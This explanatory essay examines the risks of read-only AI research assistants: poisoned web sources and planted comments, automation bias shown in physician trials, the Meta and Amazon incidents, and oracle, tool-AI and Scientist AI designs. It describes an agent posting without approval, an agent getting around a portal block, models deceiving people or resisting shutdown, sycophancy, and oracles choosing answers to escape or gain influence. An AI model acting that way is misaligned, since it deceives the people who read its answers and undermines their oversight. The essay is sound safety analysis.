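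The lower figure is probably closer to what an ordinary user would have seen, but it comes from 416 answers to only 13 questions. The two explanations are compatible. Maristany de las Casas (2025) writes in *Talking points* that hostile states may target data voids on purpose, and Lawfare describes how a story that has spread through fringe outlets can fill one. A network that publishes millions of articles will be the only source on many small subjects, whether or not it planned to influence chatbots on them. Both tests are from early 2025, so they are weak evidence about current models.

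### Five pages with one origin

The Pravda sites repeat other people's material, so agreement among 150 of them is not 150 pieces of evidence. Repetition can also be mistaken for independent evidence when no propaganda is involved. Suppose Ines's assistant reads on five pages that card readers from Tillwise, an invented company, fail on only 0.3% of payments, the lowest rate of any brand, and reports that "multiple independent sources" agree.

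The pages are a trade magazine, a comparison site, a business blog, a video description and a forum comment. The magazine took the figure from a Tillwise press release, which was based on a survey of 40 Tillwise customers. The comparison site cites the magazine, the blog cites the comparison site, and the video links to the blog. The forum comment cites nothing but uses the same wording. The people who repeated Tillwise's figure may all have done so honestly.

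Ines can estimate how much the five pages should change her mind. Let L be how many times likelier a source is to make the claim if it is true than if it is false, and m the number of independent origins. Then:

odds after reading = odds before reading × Lᵐ

Suppose she initially thinks there is a 20% chance that Tillwise is the most reliable (odds of 1 to 4), and that L is 3 for an honest test.

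| What the five pages are | Lᵐ | Chance that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| Five separate tests | 3⁵ = 243 | 98% |
| One honest test and four copies | 3 | 43% |
| Five copies of a claim Tillwise would have made anyway | 1 | 20% |

An assistant that counts pages would treat the third case like the first. The copies add no evidence if nobody checked the figure before repeating it. If the magazine had tested some readers itself, its page would count as a second origin.

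### What a citation proves

People often recommend checking an agent's citations, which catches invented sources and misquotations. Luo and colleagues cite a 2023 study which found that citations fully supported only about half of the sentences in AI search answers. But this check only shows whether a source exists and supports the sentence, so all five Tillwise pages would pass.

A planted comment would too. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, Co-STORM recommended an invented Mexican restaurant in Austin, Texas, and cited the Reddit page where they had added the recommendation. If a real page were poisoned this way, a reader who opened it would find the restaurant there and might feel reassured. A long report also has dozens of citations, most to legitimate pages, so a reader who checks three will probably miss the bad one.

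A reader who opens the page may not see what the agent read, because a website can send agents a different version, as Ayush Paul's did. Luo and colleagues found no study of this trick being used on research agents, although spammers have long used it on search engines.

### Which defences help?

The simplest defence is to exclude sources with a bad reputation. *TildeOpen LLM* reports removing the Pravda network's sites from the model's training data, which keeps the articles out of what the model learns but not out of a later web search. Excluding sites by reputation also fails when strangers can post on a respected site. Zhang and colleagues blocked Co-STORM from using eight sites that accept public contributions, including Reddit and Wikipedia. Comments planted on those sites could no longer reach it, and its average quality score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They still argue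 that blocking makes reports worse, and that the score barely shows this because it mostly reflects how well the model writes. Their concern applies in Ines's case, since complaints from other shopkeepers may be the best evidence about card readers.

Screening the text itself works less well. Zhang and colleagues tested three programs that flag unnatural writing. The best scored 0.675 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it did so because the planted text read more smoothly than real people's comments. A filter that removed odd-looking text would therefore have discarded genuine comments first. In *SafeSearch*, a second model that looked for unreliable websites caught 44% of them and roughly halved the attacks' success rate. Warning the main model that some websites might be unreliable did little, even though it could identify many of them when that was its only task.

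Cross-checking has the best measured effect, at least against a single bad page. When Dong and colleagues let GPT-4.1-mini decide how often to search, it gave the bad answer about 74% of the time. The rate fell to 50% when they forced it to search three times, and to 37% with nine searches. But the bad website appeared only in the first search, so every later search returned ordinary results. Flooding the results with bad pages would remove much of this benefit. Luo and colleagues describe a test of ten agents in which false pages cited one another, and the agents became worse at recognising suspicious evidence. Telling the agents to verify claims made them check more but rarely made them drop a claim they had already accepted.

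An assistant can avoid counting copies as separate evidence by tracing each claim to its origin. For the Tillwise figure, it would trace the pages back to the press release and count one source instead of five. This is hard when a page doesn't name its source, as with the forum comment, though an identical figure or phrase is a useful clue. Luo and colleagues tested a simpler version, which tags material with its source. Tagging reduced the effect of their invented measure without making the reports less useful, but an attacker could get around it by spreading the bait over several sites.

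An agent can also show where sources disagree. This would help Ines if one page reported that Tillwise readers often fail, but it can also give a bad source too much credit. In the Pravda study, about a third of the answers that cited the network without endorsing its claims presented it as one side of "conflicting reports". The agent would be more useful if it said what each source based its claim on. For Tillwise, it would cite a survey of 40 customers by the company that sells the readers.

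### Is ordinary web search any safer?

A person using a search engine sees many of the same pages. Dong and colleagues classed 4.3% of 8,933 highly ranked results as content farms or similarly unreliable sites, even though no attack was involved. *SWARM* (2026), a multilingual collection of search results, includes pages that support Russian propaganda. Companies paid to influence search rankings long before chatbots existed.

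The main difference is that an agent's summary often removes the signs that a source is weak. If Ines had found the Tillwise comment through a search engine, she could have seen that it was one anonymous comment, perhaps with no replies. In the restaurant example, the summary described a place as "highly recommended" on the basis of 12 words in a Reddit extract. Google's AI Overviews once suggested putting glue in pizza sauce because of an 11-year-old Reddit comment that most people would have recognised as a joke if they had seen the original.

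The agent also has the advantage of doing more research. It can open more pages than Ines would, and it ran nine searches about a card reader, which is more than most shopkeepers would run. None of these studies gave people and agents the same manipulated search results, so it is unclear which would make more mistakes. The answer probably depends on the question. The extra reading should help with a popular product that has many real reviews. If the product is obscure, the agent may find only the seller's claims and present them confidently, while a list of results would at least have shown Ines how few sources there were.

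## Do people check an agent's advice before they act on it?

Ines's assistant can recommend a card reader but can't buy one. If she orders whatever it recommends, she gives it indirect write access, limited only by how well she checks its answers.

Let w be the share of the agent's answers that are wrong, and f the share of wrong answers that the person acts on. The chance that an answer leads to a harmful action is then:

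P(harm) = w × f

If 4% of the assistant's answers are wrong and Ines acts on half of those, 2% of its answers end in a mistake. The fraction of wrong answers acted on, f, is 1 for an agent that acts without approval. It is also 1 if a person approves everything, so requiring that person's approval prevents no mistakes.

When an assistant makes fewer errors, people may act on a larger share of them, because they tend to check a tool less once it is usually right. Suppose an update halves the assistant's error rate from 4% to 2%, but Ines checks less and starts acting on 80% of its wrong answers instead of 50%. The chance of harm then falls only from 2% to 1.6%.

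She could lower f by ignoring half of what the assistant tells her, but she would also lose half of its good advice. A useful check makes her act on right answers much more often than on wrong ones. Anthropic's figures for Claude Code suggest that the difference can be small. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, and the paid testers in its experiment let through 86% of the dangerous commands. The gap of 11 percentage points is only a rough guide, because these were different people in different conditions.

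### What happened at Meta and Amazon

In March 2026 a Meta employee asked a technical question on an internal forum. The Information, a technology news site, reported that another engineer used an in-house agent to analyse the question, and that the agent posted its answer to the forum without the engineer's approval. The answer was wrong. NDTV's *Rogue AI Agent At Meta Exposes Sensitive Data* reports that an employee followed it, and that for about two hours staff could see sensitive company and user data they weren't authorised to see. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating.

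Meta's spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, said that "no user data was mishandled". She also said the employee knew the answer came from a bot, citing a notice in the footer and the employee's own reply in the thread. According to Clayton, the agent only answered a question, and an engineer who had known better or made other checks would have avoided the problem.

Clayton meant this partly as a defence of the agent, but it also accurately describes the indirect route. The footer showed where the advice came from, which gave the employee a general reason for caution but no sign that this answer was wrong.

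The agent could post to the forum, so it was not read-only. It posted without approval, bypassing the engineer who had requested the analysis and might have spotted the mistake. But the post alone exposed no data, and the outcome would have been the same if the engineer had pasted the answer into the forum without reading it. Nik Kairinos, who runs the AI safety company RAIDS AI, said in ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* that the agent needed no privileged access to cause a breach, only a person who trusted its output.

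Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week of the same month. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that one of them stopped shoppers from checking out or seeing prices for six hours. Amazon said publicly that only one of the incidents involved AI tools. In that case, an engineer followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon did not say which incident this was, so the advice may have been unrelated to the six-hour outage.

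Nobody disputes the wiki story, but Amazon and the press disagree about how large a part AI played overall. The Financial Times saw two versions of an internal document, and the earlier one listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents going back months. CNBC reported that Dave Treadwell, the executive in charge of the retail site's infrastructure, told staff that safeguards for generative AI were not fully established and that the company would add "controlled friction" to changes in critical systems. Amazon says none of the incidents involved AI-written code, and it denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools.

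Amazon nevertheless calls the cause of that incident "unrelated to AI". Like Meta, it blames the person who acted, though it also blames systems that let the error spread further than it should have. That may be a fair judgement about responsibility, but a company that records such incidents as human error won't find them when it counts the harm its agents have done. Bad advice is therefore probably under-reported compared with deletions like the ones at Replit and PocketOS, where the agent's own command is in the logs.

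The engineer at Amazon could also have checked the advice against its source, an outdated wiki, and found that the two matched. Only someone who looked at the live system or the age of the page would have noticed the error.

### Physicians who received wrong suggestions

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice without checking it enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, traces the idea to research on aviation. Most of the good experiments with language models come from medicine, where researchers can write cases with known answers and score physicians' responses.

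Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) described a randomised trial of this kind in *Trust or Verify?* and reported the results in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult conventional sources and a suggestion from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for each case. Half the physicians received the model's real suggestions. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six suggestions.

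| | Real suggestions | Errors in three of six | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

These averages understate the effect of a wrong suggestion, because half of the second group's cases had correct ones. If both groups did equally well on those cases, the second group's accuracy on the altered cases was:

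2 × 76.1% − 90.5% ≈ 62%

That is a drop of about 29 points, or about 37 after adjustment. The physicians still reached the right diagnosis in more than half of the cases where the suggestion was wrong. Some may not have looked at the suggestion, since only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

The cases were fictitious, so the physicians may have been less careful than usual. But the 50% error rate was far higher than a usable product would have, and this could have made them more careful, because catching one error gives a person reason to look for the next.

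Nobody in the trial worked without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. Other experiments suggest that it is. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals. Correct advice made them far more likely to decide correctly, but incorrect advice made them significantly less accurate than they were alone. In an older study summarised by McKnight's Senior Living, clinicians diagnosed 73.0% of cases correctly on their own, and a systematically biased AI model reduced that by 11.3 percentage points.

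### Does expertise protect people?

*Augmentation or erosion?* cites a study by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate of automation bias in clinicians. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms and showed them suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
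|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience roughly doubled the radiologists' resistance to wrong suggestions, but the most experienced group's accuracy still fell by 37 points. The study used no real AI product, so it measures how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from a machine.

Other studies found experts more resistant to wrong advice. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists chose the right next step in 84.0% of breast-imaging assessments when the model's estimate was right, and in 67.3% when the researchers had made it wrong. The decline came from trainees in their early years, and advanced trainees did about as well in both cases.

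*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes a larger study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. Orson Xu and colleagues tested nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, with an AI tool that diagnosed skin conditions and explained its reasoning. Experienced physicians kept their accuracy when the tool was wrong, but medical students deferred to it more. For members of the public, the explanations raised accuracy by about 13% when the tool was right and lowered it by about 21% when the tool was wrong.

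If those two figures are in percentage points, the explanations help the public on average only if the tool's accuracy, a, satisfies:

13a > 21(1 − a), so a > 62%

A good diagnostic tool should manage that, so this is an argument against fluent explanations from mediocre tools more than against explanations in general. Xu says the difference arises because experts can compare an explanation with what they already know, while for other people the explanation becomes part of the evidence. When Ines's assistant explains a clause in her lease, the explanation may be clear and sensible, but she has no knowledge of property law to compare it with.

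Even the physicians deferred more when they saw the tool's suggestion before forming their own opinion, and explanations shown first had a particularly strong effect. This order may partly explain why Dratsch's radiologists did so much worse, though the ten correct suggestions at the start probably mattered too.

Explanations also did little to help clinicians catch errors in the study that McKnight's summarises. Clinicians' accuracy fell by 9.1 points when the biased model's predictions came with explanations and by 11.3 points when they didn't, a difference that was not statistically significant.

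### Good advice that people don't use

People also ignore advice that would have helped them. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a randomised trial from 2024, tested 50 physicians in family, internal and emergency medicine, 24 of whom were still in training. One group could use a language model and conventional sources, and the other had conventional sources alone. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, and the difference was not significant. But the model working alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. The physicians who had the model could have got better answers from it, but they either didn't ask in the right way or didn't accept the answers.

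This counts against any remedy that just makes people more suspicious. If Ines distrusts everything her assistant tells her about the lease, she may ignore a correct warning and pay an increase that the lease doesn't allow.

The people who gain the most from advice are often the least able to catch its errors. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions significantly improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists. When the model's answers were biased, much of the improvement disappeared. Restricting an agent's advice to experts would avoid many mistakes but also remove most of the benefit.

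Human review does catch errors. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of automated heart-rhythm readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs. That is serious for the patients, but f is still only about 0.25, compared with 0.86 for the testers who reviewed Claude Code's commands. One likely reason is that clinicians can look at the heart trace and are trained to read it, while the testers had to judge a line of code in the middle of another task, often after dozens of harmless prompts.

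### Warnings about a particular answer

A general warning, such as the footer on the Meta agent's post, applies equally to right and wrong answers. Sheikh and Alizai, who both worked on the trial in Pakistan, tested more specific cues with their colleagues in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, and again put serious errors into the suggestions for three cases. Half the physicians saw only the suggestions. The other half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and an accuracy rating and coloured traffic light for each suggestion. Each rating was an average from three language models of different families.

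The physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be slight or large. The 7.6-point estimate is about half of the 14 points by which errors lowered scores in the earlier trial, although the two trials used different models and different physicians. Everyone in the treatment group saw both the benchmark figure and the traffic light, so we can't tell from the trial which one helped. The traffic light seems more likely, since only it distinguished one suggestion from another.

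A traffic light like this depends on the other models making different mistakes. If three models had checked the advice at Amazon by reading the same outdated wiki, they would probably have agreed with it, and a green light would have made the engineer more confident in a wrong answer.

### Systems built to persuade

The errors in these trials did not serve any goal of the system, and as far as anyone knows, neither did the errors at Meta and Amazon. But a company can build a system to change people's minds. This problem is separate from outsiders planting falsehoods in an agent's sources, and from a system choosing its answers to serve its own aims.

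*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), a paper co-written by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The experiments compared AI systems with ordinary people, the winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their issues, researched them beforehand, practised live for hours and could earn bonuses of £1,000.

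In the final experiment, participants could give real money to Save the Children. The AI raised donations more than three times as effectively as canvassers from a UK fundraising firm. This is stronger evidence of persuasion than a change in stated opinions, because donating cost the participants money.

All the conversations were in text, which probably favored the AI, because the canvassers couldn't use their voice and presence as they usually do. A donation to a well-known charity is also easy to agree to. The result doesn't establish that an AI could talk an engineer into opening a database to the whole company, or Ines into signing a bad lease.

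The experiments also suggest that the AI won because it could produce more information, faster. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message lengths, coached experts matched it. An ordinary assistant also produces long, detailed answers within seconds, so it may be persuasive even if nobody intended it to be. If so, Ines would find both its right and wrong answers more convincing, and act on more of both. She could ask for a short answer and the relevant clause of the lease, so that she has less to check and is less likely to be swayed by the amount of detail.

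### What makes a check effective?

Reviewers need more than time to catch errors. The physicians in Pakistan had an average of 12.5 minutes per case and still missed many. The number of decisions also matters. The testers of Claude Code caught fewer dangerous commands as the prompts accumulated. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people also defer more as an answer becomes harder to verify. If an assistant quotes the clause, names the file and gives its date, Ines can notice an expired lease in seconds.

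Expertise helps in nearly every study, but Ines can't become a property lawyer to check one answer. She can pay one for an hour before she signs a five-year lease, though it wouldn't be worth the fee for a card reader.

She also needs information that doesn't come from the agent or its sources, and asking the assistant whether it is sure doesn't provide any. The engineer at Amazon could have checked the live system's current settings or tried the change on a copy. Ines could phone another tenant in the building. Xu's results suggest that she should also write down her own view before she reads the assistant's, which takes almost no effort.

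Nobody can do all this for every answer, so it makes sense to concentrate on the few that could do serious damage. In an invented example, Ines gets 500 answers a year, of which 20 are wrong. Two of the wrong answers concern decisions worth £2,000 each, and the other 18 concern decisions worth £20 each.

| How she checks | Wrong answers she acts on | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, lightly | 50% of both kinds | £2,000 + £180 = £2,180 |
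| Only the large decisions, thoroughly | 10% of the large, 90% of the small | £400 + £324 = £724 |

When she checks selectively, she acts on more wrong answers, about 16 instead of 10, but loses a third as much money. However, large decisions can be hard to recognise in advance. The employee at Meta presumably thought of the forum answer as a routine technical fix. Software can help because it can detect some dangerous actions, whether a person or an agent suggested them. A system that requires a second person's approval before anyone opens user data to more staff would have interrupted the employee at Meta. Limits on how far one change can spread would have contained the engineer's mistake at Amazon.

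## Would a very capable AI that only answers questions be safe?

Unlike the models in the diagnostic trials, an AI far more capable than its users might give a misleading answer because of the effects that answer would have. People debated this possibility long before current assistants existed.

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, discuss an "oracle", an AI whose only way of acting on the world is to answer questions. The case for building one has three steps:

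1. The system has no means of acting except its answers.
2. It therefore can't harm anyone directly.
3. Any harm has to pass through a person who reads an answer, so safety depends on that person.

If engineers can isolate the system, the first two steps are hard to dispute. The third moves the risk to the readers without any reason to think they can handle it. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

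One objection is that answers change what people do, whether or not the system has goals. Another is that a system with goals could choose answers for their effects, even without lying. Suppose its goal requires more computing power, and a government asks it which of two sensible economic policies is better. It could recommend the one that leads to more data centres, and nobody reading the answer would see anything wrong with it.

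*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) mentions informal games in which one person played an oracle and tried to talk another into releasing it, with surprising success. These games are weak evidence, but later experiments have found AI systems more persuasive than human experts when communicating by text.

### Rewarding only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke deliberately assumed the worst. Their oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and maximises a reward, which is a numerical score. At least one possible answer would make people release it, and release would earn it the highest reward available. Their "counterfactual oracle" is meant to be safe even then. It handles each question as follows:

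1. The oracle produces an answer, and a random process decides whether to erase it.
2. Usually it doesn't. The software shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.
3. Occasionally it does, and nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits for the real outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

The reward is:

R = I × S(F, o)

I is 1 if the answer is erased before anyone reads it and 0 otherwise, F is the true value, o is the oracle's answer, and S is a score such as −(F − o)², which is highest on average when the oracle gives its honest expectation of F. Every answer that people read earns zero, so the oracle gains nothing by manipulating its readers. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) also uses a causal diagram to show that events in the actual world no longer affect the reward, so the oracle has no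 incentive to influence them.

To test the idea, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. One of them makes a profit of 6 if nobody reads a forecast. If investors do read one, the profit becomes 70% of that plus 60% of the forecast. The trained oracle predicts 6, and after publication the company makes:

0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8

The oracle's error fell to zero on the forecasts nobody read, but not on the published ones. It predicts what would happen if nobody saw its forecast, and publishing the forecast changes the outcome. A published forecast of 10.5 would have been exactly right, since 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5, but nothing leads this oracle to give it.

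People sometimes want to know what would happen if nobody read the AI's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that a good warning should turn out false, because people act on it. If Ines asks what will go wrong in her shop next year, she wants to hear what would happen if nobody warned her.

The design has other drawbacks. The oracle learns only from erased answers, so if one answer in 100 is erased, learning from 500 answers takes about 50,000 questions. The automatic system must also score each answer without help. To ask whether a medical treatment works, doctors would have to commit to testing it even when they never see the prediction. And if they respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle, the first may predict what happens after people read the second oracle's answer.

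More fundamentally, the guarantee covers only a system that maximises exactly this reward. If training produced a system with some other goal, that system might accept zero reward to influence its readers.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose a "low-bandwidth" oracle, which can choose only from a short list of answers that people consider safe. It's hard to manipulate anyone with "yes" or "no". But if people split a question with 1,024 possible answers between two such oracles, each giving five bits of the answer, the two halves could form a dangerous message that neither could send alone. People should therefore check and reward the first half before asking for the second.

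### Forecasts that come true because people read them

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. A system doesn't need to be clever or have goals to make such predictions.

Suppose Ines's bank can survive as long as no more than 30% of its depositors withdraw their money this month. Normally 4% do. An oracle then publishes a probability p that the bank will fail, and the share who withdraw rises to 4% + 0.5p. The bank has a 2% chance of failing if it stays within the limit and a 99% chance if it doesn't. (All these figures are invented.)

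| Published forecast of failure | Depositors who withdraw | Actual chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 2% |
| 2% | 5% | 2% |
| 50% | 29% | 2% |
| 99% | 53.5% | 99% |

The forecasts of 2% and 99% are both accurate, but the 99% forecast is accurate only because the oracle published it. In general, if q(p) is the chance of an event after someone publishes forecast p, and q₀ is its chance with no forecast, a forecast is self-fulfilling in this sense when q(p) = p but q₀ is far from p.

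Perdomo and colleagues call a predictor "performatively stable" if it is calibrated against the outcomes that follow when people act on its predictions. The 2% and 99% forecasts are both stable in this sense. If a developer keeps retraining the oracle on the outcomes that followed its last forecast, any starting forecast above 52% ends at 99%, and any lower one ends at 2%.

Scoring the oracle on accuracy doesn't rule out the bank run either. An accurate forecast has an expected squared error of p(1 − p), which is 0.0196 if the forecast chance of a run is 2% and 0.0099 if it is 99%. The 99% forecast scores better because the outcome is more certain. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) raises the same worry more generally by constructing predictors that shape events and still make predictions that no efficient test can tell apart from the true outcomes. It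 then questions whether such predictions are worth having.

A counterfactual oracle would forecast 2%, because that is the bank's chance of failing if nobody reads the forecast. Unlike in the company example, this forecast stays accurate once it is public.

### Will people keep building tools?

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, an AI safety organisation now called MIRI, for neglecting a simpler option, "tool AI". As he defines it in a passage quoted in *Tools versus agents*, a tool AI calculates which action would best achieve some result, then explains the action, its likely effects and the alternatives. An "agent AI" does the same calculation and carries out the action. His example of a tool, reprinted in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps, which plans routes better than he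 could but does not try to achieve a goal. Asked to prevent human suffering, a tool might list killing everyone as one plan and curing all diseases as another, and a person could reject the first.

The proposal depends on the explanation being honest. A commenter in *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”* discusses a system that is asked to get rid of a patient's disease and satisfies the request by giving him a report so frightening that he kills himself. The commenter replies that a tool would choose its answer separately from how to present it, so it would not word the answer to make it come true. Google Maps works that way, but a language model generates the content and the wording together.

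An honest AI that only answers questions can also advise its owner to let it act. *Tools want to become agents* points out that the AI is itself one of its owner's most useful resources, so the best plan will often use it. If Ines asks how to spend less time on paperwork, her assistant could correctly advise her to let it send emails and pay bills.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Institute's co-founder, argued in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* that tool AI was not an obvious solution. According to *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, he thought that a tool AI would be difficult to build and that developers might not choose to build one.

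Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that agents will outcompete AIs that only answer questions, for two reasons. Agents are worth more because they do the work instead of waiting for a person to do it. They also reason better because they can choose which data to examine, which software to use and when to stop.

Commercial evidence supports the first argument. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, observes that AI companies build agents because their customers want them, and most of the MCP tools that developers download can now act. Karnofsky's side can reply that language models get much of their knowledge from predicting a fixed body of text, without acting, so a tool may not be much less capable than an agent. The example of Ines's assistant partly answers both sides. It is a tool in Karnofsky's sense, because it leaves the emailing to her, but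 it chooses its own searches, which is the kind of agency that Gwern thinks makes a system smarter.

### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues revived the idea of a powerful system without goals. They called it Scientist AI and hoped it could help with research, including research on building smarter AI safely. Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, founded the non-profit LawZero to develop it.

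Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed design so far in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Its central component is a Predictor, which estimates the probability that a statement is true, given a context. Two features are meant to keep the Predictor from acquiring goals.

The first is how the Predictor learns from text. Software labels nearly every source as a record of what someone said. If the Flat Earth Society writes that the Earth is accelerating upwards, the Predictor learns that the society made that claim, and treats the acceleration as a separate hypothesis with very little support. The interviewer Robert Wiblin describes the aim as replacing "What would a human say next?" with "What is probably true?" The Predictor then treats text in which people scheme or plead for their lives as evidence about people instead of behaviour to imitate.

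The second is "consequence-invariant" training. The developers fix the training data in advance and never reward or select a Predictor for what happens after people use its answers. The Predictor can still predict those effects. In the bank example, it could predict that either answer, 2% or 99%, would come true if given. Ordinary code outside the Predictor would then choose between them using rules that people had written and checked. The same code withholds any answer that the Predictor estimates would raise the chance of serious harm too much.

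The paper's main result is a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

To define R, group all possible Predictors by how well they score in training. R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group before training starts, and C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance is at most one in a million. If C is 100 million, the limit is one in ten, which is no comfort. (These values are invented.)

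The inequality is not very surprising, so the safety case depends on whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would take many coordinated underestimates of risk, which a random Predictor is very unlikely to produce. They argue that C is small because nothing in training rewards those underestimates. Both claims are plausible, but they are based on reasoning about a design rather than measurements of a trained system.

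Critics of predictors in general would dispute the claim about C. One argument in *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* is that the model which best fits the data may itself choose outputs for their consequences, because that kind of reasoning works on many problems. If so, training could favour dangerous Predictors without anyone rewarding harm. A commenter replies that developers fit predictors to past observations, which a predictor can't influence. I find the reply convincing about what training rewards, but it doesn't settle what else a very capable model might learn during training. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that such a model could hold beliefs it can't express in words, and that they have only partly solved the problem of uncovering those beliefs.

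Their guarantee also doesn't cover several problems that matter for a product: honest mistakes, malicious users, prompt injection, interactions between Predictors, and agents that other people build on top of a Predictor. Gwern's argument applies to these agents, because a short program could repeatedly ask an honest Predictor which action is most likely to make money, and then take that action. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore treats Scientist AI as one component to be used alongside independent checks on the whole system. Scientist AI could, for example, estimate the risk of a software patch that an agent proposes.

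LawZero is still developing the components. In July, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chip maker NVIDIA to train and evaluate them at scale. The Canadian and German governments are funding the next phase with C$300 million, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. Some of this money will probably go to repeating work that companies have already done, because the design doesn't start from an existing language model.

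### Which arguments apply to present read-only agents?

Ines's assistant plans, makes many tool calls and sends requests to strangers' servers before it answers. It is therefore not an oracle, and even the first step of the safety argument fails for it.

| Argument | Does it require a stable aim? | Does it apply to Ines's assistant? |
|---|---|---|
| Answers cause harm through people | No | Yes |
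| A forecast makes itself true | No | Yes, if enough people receive it |
| The best plan gives the AI more access | No | Yes |
| The system picks answers to gain influence or escape | Yes | Unproven |
| Harmless answers combine into a harmful plan | Yes, if deliberate | Unproven |

An AI system's forecasts can cause trouble even if the system has no stable aim, meaning one that it keeps from one task to the next and that its developers didn't give it. If a million shopkeepers ask similar assistants about a supplier, and all hear that it may run out of stock, their orders could empty its warehouse.

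Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, falls somewhere between the two groups. Developers train most current models partly on people's ratings of their answers, which rewards an answer for its effect on the rater. Bengio and colleagues blame this training for sycophancy. An assistant trained this way may agree too readily that Ines's landlord is in the wrong, even if it has no aim beyond the conversation.

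An aim that lasts for a single task can also cause harm. The OpenAI agent that got around a block on Australia's Medicare portal was looking for information it needed for its task. Bengio and colleagues cite tests in which models deceived people or resisted being shut down, but such tests don't show whether a model has the same aim from one task to the next.

Ines can't tell from one answer whether the assistant slanted it or made a mistake. A provider with millions of answers could look for a pattern. Ordinary mistakes about permissions should sometimes favour giving the assistant more access and sometimes less, so if they nearly always favoured more, the provider would have good reason to investigate. The pattern alone wouldn't prove that the assistant had an aim of its own, since biased training data could also produce it.
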